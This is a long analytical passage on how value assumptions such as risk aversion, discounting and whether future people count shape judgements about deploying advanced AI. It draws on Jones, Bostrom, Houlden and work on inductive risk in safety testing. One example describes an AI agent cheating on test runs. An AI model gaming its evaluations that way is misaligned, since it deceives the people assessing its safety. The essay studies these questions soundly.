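Some estimates of the risk are far above the boundary. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an example from the AI Futures Project in which developing AI at full speed brings a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control within 18 months. If losing control is as bad as extinction, incomes would have to grow more than 250-fold in a year to justify starting. For someone who accepts the 75% estimate, the value of γ makes little difference to the decision.

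This kind of agreement is neutral only between the values the analyst has considered. With δ at 2%, the advice to stop fails for any γ below 0.8. If γ is 0.5, wellbeing eventually grows by 5% a year, faster than the 2% yearly fall in the chance of survival. Expected wellbeing then rises without limit the longer the society uses the AI, even though extinction becomes almost certain. Rejecting the conclusion that the society should keep using the AI, as most people would, is a value judgement.

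The boundary also varies with γ if incomes would grow without AI. Jones's simple model assumes that they wouldn't, but Tom Houlden's post *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extends the model by adding ordinary growth of 2% a year. With a γ very close to 1 and a yearly risk of 1%, this cuts the best period of use from 37 years to 15. AI adds less because people will get richer anyway, and how much less depends on γ. If we also discount future wellbeing at 2% a year, the boundary falls to about 1.1% for a γ of 1, 0.6% for a γ of 2 and 0.4% for a γ of 3. Everyone still agrees to stop at a risk of 2%, but only people with a γ of 1 now want to start at 1%, where everyone had agreed to before.

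### Where the figure of 6 comes from

The boundary avoids the dispute about γ, but it depends on the value of a year of life, which is also disputed. Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), allows for values of a statistical life from $5 million to $15 million. The boundary falls to about 1.1% at $15 million and rises to about 3.2% at $5 million. At $5 million, a risk of 2% therefore no longer rules out using the AI. The choice of γ then matters again, because the best period of use is 19 years for a γ of 1, four years for a γ of 2 and two years for a γ of 3.

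Better data might narrow that range, but an analyst would still have to decide whether willingness to pay is the right measure. Like ordinary cost-benefit analysis, Jones's calculation treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people feel differently, which could justify more caution. In effect, they think 6 is too low, and a survey of what people pay for safer cars wouldn't show that they are wrong.

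The figure is also an average. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years' income to someone who lives on $20,000, but 13 years' income to someone who lives on $80,000. At a risk of 2% a year, the poorer person should want to use the AI for about five years and accept a 10% chance of extinction. The richer person should refuse even at 1% a year. The difference is much smaller if γ is 1. A year of life is then worth 5.3 years' income to the poorer person and 6.7 to the richer one, and both should refuse at 2% a year.

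Jones concludes that poor people, and poor countries, may be more willing to accept risk from AI. In the three-policy example, however, the poorest group feared immediate release the most. The results differ because Jones assumes everyone's income grows at the same rate. If most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies, so that the poorer person's income grew at 2% instead of 10%, the highest yearly risk she should accept would fall from 4% to 0.8%.

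Everyone faces the same risk of extinction, so even if the gains were shared equally, somebody would have to decide whose level of acceptable risk to use. An average based on willingness to pay gives more influence to people with more money. If nobody should face more risk than they would accept, the most cautious person, who may well be rich, sets the limit for everyone.

### If AI also lets people live longer

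Growth of 10% a year might come with cures for cancer and heart disease. Jones uses a second model to see how much difference these cures would make. In this model, the society decides once whether to adopt the AI permanently, and faces a single risk of extinction if it does. Without AI, incomes grow by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The table shows the highest risk worth taking in four cases.

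| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite income | Infinite income and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For someone with a γ of 2 or 3, halving the death rate matters far more than making everybody infinitely rich, because extra income can raise wellbeing only up to a limit that doesn't apply to extra years of life. Jones describes mortality and extinction as in the same units because, for an individual, both are ways of dying.

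We can check most of this effect by hand. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year, and the 1% death rate works like a further discount, for a total of 2%. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of wellbeing worth a third more. A society that gains a third if it survives breaks even at a 25% risk of extinction, whatever its γ.

Whether AI would halve the death rate is a factual question, and it therefore matters more here than the choice between a γ of 2 and a γ of 3. But the result depends on treating deaths from extinction like any other deaths. Someone who thinks humanity's survival has value beyond the lives of individuals could want to live 200 years and still reject a 25% risk of extinction to do so. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes the individual's perspective and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery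 for an otherwise fatal condition.

Lowering the discount rate can also raise or lower the acceptable risk. Jones tries lowering it from 1% to −0.45%, a negative rate that is possible because he subtracts the birth rate. With γ at 2 and infinite income, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3% if death rates stay the same, since extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If death rates halve, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too.

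### Whether to pause first

Jones's models don't include the option of making the AI safer before using it. Houlden adds this option by supposing that a six-month pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. Houlden also assumes that incomes grow by 2% a year during the pause, and that AI raises growth to 30% a year afterwards.

Houlden found that the pause raised expected wellbeing only when γ was low, and then only if the discount rate was also low or the pause achieved the larger reduction in risk. This is surprising, since people with a high γ accept so little risk that we might expect them to favour the pause. In the best case, the pause added 3.27% to the value of the future. In other cases, the delay lost more value than the added safety gained, with net losses of around 0.4%.

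The reason is probably that people with a high γ would limit their risk by stopping use of the AI early rather than by starting late. In Jones's simple model with 30% growth, someone with a γ of 1 should use the AI for 80 years, while someone with a γ of 2 should stop after five. Reducing the yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points therefore removes about eight percentage points of accumulated risk for the first person but only half a point for the second.

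Houlden also modelled pauses that cut the risk by 10% or 20% for each year they lasted, and looked for the best length. At 10%, a five-year pause would reduce a yearly risk of 1% to about 0.6%. His original results suggested that pausing was worthwhile only if γ or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code, which had found the best pause among similar options but missed better ones that were less similar. In the corrected results, pausing is worthwhile in more cases.

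This mistake shows why such models need to be read carefully. A reader of the original table might have concluded that only people with unusual values could support a long pause, even though part of the disagreement came from a programming error.

### Is γ a fact about people?

Economists estimate γ from people's behaviour, but these estimates don't necessarily tell an analyst which value is right. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, regard 1.5 as a reasonable estimate for individuals. They calculated the risk of immediate extinction that a benevolent planner would accept if AI raised growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and found that it fell extremely fast as γ rose. The last column below repeats their calculation, with a discount rate of 3%, but uses Jones's value of 6 for a year of life.

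| γ | Acceptable risk | Implied value of a year of life, in years of income | Acceptable risk if that value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

Growiec and Prettner's formula sets wellbeing to zero at one unit of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 units. Raising γ in this formula therefore also raises the value of a year of life, which reaches an implausible 47,000 years' income when γ is 2. Jones adjusts his formula so that a year of life today is worth 6 years' income whatever γ is. With that adjustment, γ still makes a large difference to the acceptable risk, but most of the fall from 45% to 0.001% disappears.

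Even a good estimate of people's γ would come from ordinary changes in income, but the AI gamble involves a 55-fold increase, and nobody has observed how much people would value that. Houlden mentions Philip Trammell's related point that new products may raise the limit on wellbeing. An infinitely rich person a thousand years ago couldn't have bought antibiotics. If AI leads to inventions that matter as much, the gains will be larger than a fixed limit of 7 allows.

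Growiec and Prettner themselves doubt that an individual's γ can represent humanity's. A person who risks her own life may expect her children to survive her, but human extinction would leave no survivors. Growiec and Prettner also expect a few political leaders and AI executives, who may be unusually willing to take risks, to make the decision. Jones makes a similar point about entrepreneurs in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), where he also says that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

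Executives' behaviour is poor evidence of their γ. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two companies whose competition raises the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. Once the risk is high enough, each would prefer to stop if the other did. But if each would learn of the other's decision only after a long delay, both may carry on until disaster is certain, even if they are patient and have no special taste for risk. An analyst who inferred a low γ from this behaviour would be wrong, because the companies carry on out of fear of their rival rather than indifference to danger.

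Suppose we nevertheless knew everyone's γ, and it was 1 for some people and 3 for others. At a yearly risk of 1%, the first group would want to use the AI for 40 years and the second for 2.4. These preferences are single-peaked, so majority voting wouldn't produce a cycle. But a small majority with a γ of 1 could then impose a one-in-three chance of extinction on everyone else, and knowing everyone's γ wouldn't show that it had the right to.

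Jones avoids a low γ partly for ethical reasons. If γ is 1 or less, any chance of infinite income is worth taking unless extinction is certain. Jones writes that this "strikes me as unappealing", and adds that much of the economic literature uses a γ above 1. The literature may be evidence about how people behave, but finding a policy unappealing is a value judgement. The judgement seems sensible, and it shows that these models use γ in two ways. γ describes how people respond to changes in their own income, which evidence about behaviour can help to settle, but it also determines what risks society may take with everybody's lives, which such evidence can't help to settle.

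### Leaving γ out

An analyst can avoid choosing γ by reporting the risk and the lost income separately. Gan does this for a policy that requires an AI company to use all its computing power for safety research at first, then develop its models along their original path after a delay. Computing power grows during the delay, so the company needs a smaller share of it to follow that path and can use the rest for safety. If safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to work as claimed, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

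Gan doesn't convert one figure into the other, so readers can apply their own weights, and people with very different weights would probably accept this trade. But the 13% still depends on value assumptions. Gan values each month's services using a square root, which makes extra computing power worth less to customers who already have a lot, roughly as a γ of 0.5 does for extra income. The choice of five years matters even more, because over the first two years customers lose the entire value of the services under the same policy.

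## How counting future people changes when to deploy AI

Human extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent the births of everyone who would have lived later. Philosophers disagree about whether those missing births are a loss. On a person-affecting view, the only interests that count are those of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On an impersonal view, the wellbeing of possible future people also counts, and they could far outnumber the people alive at the time of extinction.

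The person-affecting view fits the common belief that a couple who decide not to have a child don't wrong the child. It has more trouble with choices that affect who is born. A policy that changes when people meet and have children will eventually change who is born. If the policy also makes life harder a century later, the people living then can't complain that it left them worse off, because without it they would not exist. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* makes a related argument that, other things being equal, we are required to create people who would have good lives. If so, every person-affecting view is mistaken, and the happy lives of future generations are probably an additional reason to prevent extinction.

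### Launching now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom openly adopts a person-affecting view, which here means considering what is good for people alive now. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts possible future people, for later work. He hopes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure diseases and reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, so he considers delay dangerous too.

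His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old from then on, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability of failure x, launching raises life expectancy when

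(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

This result is about average life expectancy, and most people care about more than that. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately.

### How long to wait

The more realistic choice is when to launch. Bostrom supposes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. If the risk is now 20% and falls by 10% a year, waiting one year lowers it to 18%, a gain of two percentage points. But each living person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have had an 80% chance of success if it had happened immediately. This lowers their chance of benefiting by about two points. The two effects nearly cancel, and the best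 wait is short.

In general, if m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and r the rate at which the risk falls, people should launch once the risk reaches

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

With m₀ at 1/40, m₁ at 1/1,400 and r at about 0.105, this is 18.6%, and the risk gets there after eight months.

If future life-years are discounted at 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97% to 44%. The discount rate also enters the denominator of the timing formula, so people should wait 2.6 years instead of eight months. The difference is larger if safety research is very slow. With a 50% risk that falls by only 1% a year, people should launch at once if they don't discount, but wait 29 years if they discount at 3%.

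The table gives the best waiting time under several value assumptions, with the risk falling by 10% a year throughout.

| Assumptions | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount rate, and life is twice as good after success | Launch at once | 6.7 years |
| As above, but extra years matter less to people who have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |
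| 3% discount rate, and life is ten times as good after success | Launch at once | 4.1 years |

Discounting the future sometimes makes it better to deploy AI sooner. If life after success is ten times as good and the risk is now 50%, people who don't discount should wait about nine years, while people who discount at 3% should wait about four because they care more about getting the better life soon.

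Bostrom also considers a model in which safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to work on, then slows as they run out of easier problems. In this model, the best policy is often to develop the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before deploying it. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for example by moving the work to less careful developers.

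### Who is worse off?

No single date is best for everybody. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. By Bostrom's formula, without discounting, someone who expects to live 60 more years should want to wait almost 13 years, but someone who expects to live 10 more years should want to wait four months, because they will probably die during a long wait.

Many social welfare functions give extra weight to people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours launching earlier, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and the old and sick are also less able to wait. He doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

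Giving more weight to people who are worse off moves the best deployment date earlier if that means those with few years left, the old, and later if it means those who have had few years so far, the young. Bostrom rejects the second view. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they receive a drug that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. He thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim to it just from having lived less.

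Bostrom also considers the idea that a life is like a cup that is full at about 70 years, so living much longer adds little. This would favour a significantly later launch, because the young could lose the years that matter most while the old would have little to gain. He thinks the idea is plausible mainly because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch could remove. That seems a good reason to doubt the idea, but someone could still think that everyone should get 70 years before anyone gets 1,400.

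### An illustration with future people

Bostrom's simplest model can show how much depends on leaving out possible future people. The following illustration is not in his paper. It keeps all his factual assumptions and adds F life-years of future people for each person alive today. Those life-years are lost only if humanity goes extinct, and a successful launch neither adds to them nor improves them. Launching now then beats never launching if

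(1 − x) × (1,400 + F) > 40 + F

so the highest acceptable risk is 1,360 ÷ (1,400 + F).

| Life-years of future people per living person (F) | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1,400 | 49% |
| 14,000 | 9% |
| 140,000 | 1% |

If the population stays constant, F is roughly the number of years humanity will survive. A figure of 140,000 is not extravagant, since our species is already older than that. Someone who values a year of a future person's life at a hundredth of a year of a living person's would use 1,400 instead and accept a risk of up to 49%.

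The best date moves even more. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year and no discounting, the best wait rises from eight months on the person-affecting view to about 56 years with F at 140,000. The risk at launch would then be about 0.06%, but three-quarters of the people alive today would have died while waiting. This assumes that safety research keeps up its pace for half a century, and ignores the longer lives that people born during the wait might have had. The result still fits Bostrom's 2003 argument that, on an impersonal view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

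Discounting can remove most of this difference. At 3% a year, one life-year every year forever is worth about 33 life-years today. If nobody launches superintelligence, people now alive account for about 18 of these, which leaves only 15 for everyone born later, even if humanity survives forever. Adding those 15 to the comparison lowers the limit from 44% to 30%. An analyst who counts future people but discounts their wellbeing at 3% will therefore reach conclusions much closer to the person-affecting ones than to those of someone who doesn't discount.

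The illustration also depends on what AI would do for future people. If a successful launch made their lives twice as good, the limit with F at 140,000 would be about 50% instead of 1%. If humanity faced a 10% risk of extinction from other causes, and superintelligence would remove it, the limit would be about 11%. Two people who both take the impersonal view can therefore disagree about whether to launch, and evidence about pandemics or nuclear war could help settle their disagreement.

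Counting more people can even raise the acceptable risk. Suppose the population grows by 1% a year and the benevolent planner in Growiec and Prettner's model adds up everyone's wellbeing instead of averaging it. This only lowers the discount rate, here from 3% to 2%, because each year's wellbeing counts for 1% more than the previous year's. If a year of life today is worth six years' income, the acceptable risk rises from 59% to 67% when γ is 1, but falls from 8% to 7% when γ is 2.

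Later generations, which are larger, gain a great deal from being richer when γ is 1. When γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit that people would approach through ordinary growth anyway, so later generations gain little from AI but still lose everything if humanity goes extinct.

### How much to spend on safety

Whether to count future people seems to matter less for safety spending. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks how much of its income a society should spend to make extinction less likely. His main calculation gives future generations no weight.

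People divide their income between consumption, c, and safety, x. Spending more on safety lowers the probability of extinction, δ(x). They should keep spending until

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the wellbeing they lose by giving up one more dollar of consumption. On the right, −δ′(x) is the reduction in risk that the dollar buys, V is the value of the rest of their lives if they survive, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future.

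Jones rearranges this condition to find the share of income, s, that people should spend:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × remaining risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. With deliberately low figures of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 years for the value of life, the answer is about 1.8% of GDP.

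His baseline assumes that spending is more effective. The risk of extinction is 1% over ten years, and spending could eliminate at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of the total risk. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for a decade. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

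Jones then adds one future generation the same size as today's population, and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average American, who is already about 40. This raises the best share to 29.5% of GDP. The extra spending only lowers the remaining risk from 0.67% to 0.56%, because no amount of money can push it below 0.5%. Extending Jones's formula to more generations gives about 49% for ten and 68% for a hundred. Few people would accept such sacrifices for a tiny further reduction in risk, which suggests that even many supporters of the impersonal view don't give future people full weight.

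Jones also varies his other assumptions one at a time. The lowest value he finds for the best share of GDP to spend is 5.9%, when spending can eliminate only a fifth of the risk. These results make the case for large spending look more secure than it is. When he draws all the uncertain figures at random, in 10 million simulations, the best amount is zero in 33% of them.

The results differ because several assumptions can be unfavourable at once. If the risk is 0.5% instead of 1%, the best share is 8.3%. If a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the avoidable risk instead of half, it is 7.2%. If both are true, even the first dollar costs more than it is worth, so the best share is zero. In that case the value premise matters a great deal, because counting one future generation raises the best share to about 20%. Across all the simulations, counting that generation cuts the proportion in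 which the best share is zero from 33% to 15%.

People who reject the impersonal view can still accept Jones's argument for spending at least 1% of GDP. It holds in 65% of the simulations that count no future generations and 84% of those that count one. Leaving future people out weakens his case, but in Bostrom's simplest model it can reverse the answer.

### Responsibility for a conditional conclusion

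In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström strongly criticised Bostrom for this omission. He called the passage where Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view a "deniability clause". If readers object that the paper's conclusions are reckless, Bostrom can answer that he only worked out what follows from a premise and doesn't recommend the conclusions. Häggström admitted imagining this exchange, but insisted that Bostrom is responsible for choosing what to publish now and what to postpone, especially if humanity might not survive long enough to read the postponed part.

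Bostrom had answered similar complaints from other critics in a forum discussion of the paper. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he endorses it all things considered. He thought its implications were worth working out because it might be part of a more plausible view. He added that several of his earlier papers had worked mostly from the impersonal view, which he considered even further from how governments make decisions, and asked whether his critics would condemn those papers too.

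Bostrom is right that a conditional conclusion doesn't commit its author to the condition. A person who thinks future generations matter enormously can check the 97% figure and agree that it follows. Knowing what the person-affecting view implies is also useful, since some people hold it and others may rely on it without noticing. But values guide the choice of which condition to examine, as even Weber accepted. Häggström can therefore hold Bostrom responsible for that choice without finding an error in the calculation.

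An author also has some responsibility to state a conclusion together with the premise it depends on. Bostrom's title refers to "Existing People", and he states the premise in his abstract and again just before his first model. He also writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But his closing section calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, and another commenter objected that this sentence has no "if" in it. On an impersonal view the analogy is poor, because a patient's death in surgery doesn't prevent all later generations from existing, as human extinction would.

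One critic predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison as a reason to speed up AI and ignore the assumptions behind it. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. He said it had happened to much of his other work, and that trying much harder to control his message would probably remove whatever value his writing has. This is a reasonable defence against a demand that he anticipate every misreading, but it is weaker when an author expects a particular misreading and could make it less likely with little effort. He could have shown in a paragraph how the 97% changes when future people count, without endorsing the impersonal view. Bostrom said that he had "lamely" left the analysis of how to minimise extinction risk for possible future work.

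How much an author should say about a rival premise plausibly depends on how it would change the conclusion. Jones can leave out future generations with a brief explanation, because including them would only strengthen his case for spending. When a widely held premise would reverse the conclusion, as it may in Bostrom's case, readers need to know that before they can use the result.

Häggström's other main complaint was that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban on superintelligence, which even he might find excessive. But he thinks nobody should launch it without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In the forum discussion, Bostrom had told a different critic that a surgical patient presumably makes the final decision, and that analysing the trade-offs can help her make it. He said one can study the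 consequences of a choice without settling who ought to choose. He also expected the processes that actually determine the outcome to be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate.

That reply is correct that calculating life expectancy doesn't entitle anyone to act on the result. But the comparison with surgery makes consent look simpler than it is. A surgeon can operate on one patient this year and let another wait, whereas an AI launch happens on the same day for someone with 10 years left and someone with 60. If the launch fails, it kills both, even if only one agreed to it.

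## Value judgements inside AI risk tests and safety thresholds

Jones and Bostrom started from a given chance of catastrophe, such as 1% or 20%, and worked out what followed from it under different values. If testers could supply such figures without making value judgements, the analyst could at least keep the factual part of her work neutral. Since the mid-twentieth century, philosophers of science have debated whether this is possible. The debate concerns inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one, and the harm each error does.

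### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought the usual arguments against value-free science were weak. Defenders of neutrality could accept, as Weber did, that values guide the choice of problems, and add that good scientists try to keep their biases out of their results. Rudner wanted an argument about the science itself:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses.
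2. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

We want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves that question.

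An AI company faces the same problem when it tests a model. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as holding back a safe one. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, release is better only when 99 × p is less than 1 − p, which means p must be below 1%. If releasing a dangerous model would be only 9 times as bad, the limit is 10%. With a 4% chance of danger, the company should therefore hold the model back in the first case and release it in the second, although the test results are the same.

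### Can testers just report the probability?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory has tested a sample of polio vaccine and found no active virus. The evidence might be strong enough to justify giving the vaccine to a pet monkey but not to a child, so a single verdict of safe or unsafe would fail either the doctor or the vet. The scientist should instead give them both the probability that the vaccine is safe and let each of them weigh the consequences. Similarly, if one company plans to release an AI model publicly and another wants to use it only in a locked laboratory, a tester could report the same 4% chance of danger to both.

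Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 4% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 4%, so she still had to decide that her evidence was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. He seems right on this point, because someone can think that rain is unlikely without first accepting a separate hypothesis about how likely it is.

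But besides forming an opinion, a tester must decide when to stop testing and publish. Whether another month of tests is worth the delay depends partly on how much harm a wrong figure could do. She may also have to report her opinion in a set format. If the format allows only "low", "medium" and "high", she has to decide whether 4% is low. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the formats in which they must communicate their results.

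Jeffrey admitted that his view had great, perhaps fatal, difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports a hypothesis, and it bears little resemblance to ordinary science, since physics textbooks state laws without attaching a probability to each.

### Judgements made before there is a probability

A tester who reports 4% has already made many smaller decisions. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) shows how such decisions affected research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In 1978, scientists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin for two years, and regulators relied heavily on its count of liver tumours. Pathologists re-examined the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. They reached different counts each time. The seven experts in the 1990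 review disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote. Maine relaxed its rules after their review.

In a study of rats given dioxin, a pathologist who calls every borderline liver growth harmless will miss some cancers, which could lead to weak regulation and harm the public. Calling them all cancerous will raise false alarms, which could impose needless costs on industry. Hiding which rats received dioxin would normally help, because any bias would then affect dosed and undosed rats alike. But this could not be fully hidden in the study, because the livers of rats on the higher doses showed other signs of poisoning.

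People who grade AI tests also have to judge borderline cases. Suppose an AI agent clearly cheats in 6 of 1,000 runs, and in another 20 it may have cheated or may have misunderstood the task. The cheating rate is 0.6% if the grader excuses the borderline runs and 2.6% if she counts them. If the limit is 1%, her decision determines whether the agent passes.

Douglas thinks values have a legitimate role only in deciding which errors to risk when the evidence leaves room for doubt. The harm a chemical would do is no evidence that it causes cancer, and a pathologist must not see a tumour because she wants tighter rules. Brian MacGillivray has rejected the argument from inductive risk, at least for risk assessment. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, grant that his criticisms work against some versions of the argument, but reply that research involves unavoidable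 trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. The grader's case supports their reply, because no formula will reduce both of her possible errors at once, though better records of what the agent was doing might.

### Reporting a range

The grader could publish both 0.6% and 2.6% instead of choosing between them. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, recommends this approach more generally. He criticises philosophers for assuming that scientists must accept one hypothesis and reject the rest. Researchers can instead report every possibility that fits the data and some credible assumptions, and the decision-maker can apply a rule for choosing under uncertainty.

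Suppose testers can say only that the chance of danger lies between 0.5% and 5%, and the costs are again 99 and 1. The table shows the expected cost of each choice.

| | Chance of danger is 0.5% | Chance of danger is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.495 | 4.95 |
| Hold | 0.995 | 0.95 |

Under a worst-case rule, the company compares the highest cost in each row and should hold the model. Under a best-case rule, it compares the lowest cost in each row and should release the model. Jeffrey disliked both rules because people who follow them act as if nature were either against them or on their side. He conceded that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but said that nobody had explained when.

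Manski prefers to judge choices by regret, meaning how much worse a choice turns out than the best one available. Release has a regret of 4 if the chance of danger is 5%, and holding has a regret of 0.5 if the chance is 0.5%. A company minimising its greatest possible regret should therefore hold. This rule is less cautious than the worst-case rule. If the range ran from 0.1% to 1.5%, a company would still hold under the worst-case rule but would release under the regret rule.

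Manski also points out that a planner can often limit her regret by dividing people between two policies. In the example with a range of 0.5% to 5%, the company would do best on this measure by giving the model to one user in nine. That makes sense if the harm grows with the number of users, as it might with bad medical advice, but much less sense if the danger is that a single user starts an epidemic.

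Manski wants society to choose the measure of welfare and researchers to list the possibilities. This is a better division of labour than asking a tester for a verdict, but the tester still faces some inductive risk. Somebody has to choose the decision rule, and Manski says only that several are reasonable. The tester also has to decide which assumptions are credible. If she dismisses a forecast that puts the danger at 20%, she lowers the top of the range and may change the decision. But if she accepts every assumption, the range may run from 0% to 100%, which is too wide to be useful. Manski admits that credibility is subjective and hard to define.

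### What "no significant difference" means

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks such as growing cells and producing a virus, without being taught how. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

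This means only that the evidence fell short of a conventional standard, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, but a reader could easily take it to mean that AI made no difference. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there was "nothing sacred" about such levels. Manski adds that researchers conventionally allow a larger chance, 10% to 20%, of missing a real effect, and that statistical theory gives no reason for either figure.

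In this trial, the chance of missing a real effect was much larger still, because so few people finished. If AI doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would miss the effect about 70% of the time. Researchers who want to avoid announcing false discoveries may reasonably accept that risk, but a company deciding whether to restrict a model's answers about viruses has more reason to worry about missing a real danger.

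The result also depends on whom and what the researchers count. Among all participants, 68.8% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level. Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers had registered completion of the core tasks as their main measure in advance, which stopped them from choosing a measure to suit the results. But a regulator still has to decide whether to worry about someone who completes most of the steps but not the core tasks.

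Hong and colleagues reported much more than "no significant difference." Their data fit anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with an 85.5% probability that it helped. A reader can apply her own standard to these figures, as Jeffrey wanted. Someone who reads only the verdict relies on the conventional standard, probably without noticing. The models they tested are also more than a year old now, so even a precise result would be weak evidence about current ones.

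### Where to draw the line

A company must decide whether or not to apply a safeguard even when the evidence is mixed, so it needs a threshold. Anthropic has two for biology, a lower one for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon and a higher one for help with new kinds. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

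Whether a model can help someone design a new weapon is a factual question, but a company also needs a rule for cases where it isn't sure. Suppose tests suggest a 20% chance that a model has crossed the line. Two companies could agree on that estimate and still publish opposite verdicts. One that adds safeguards only after a model is shown to be dangerous will record "not crossed", while one that leaves them out only after a model is shown to be safe will treat the line as crossed. Mowshowitz's doubt also raises the question of how far below the line a company should act in case the next model jumps over it.

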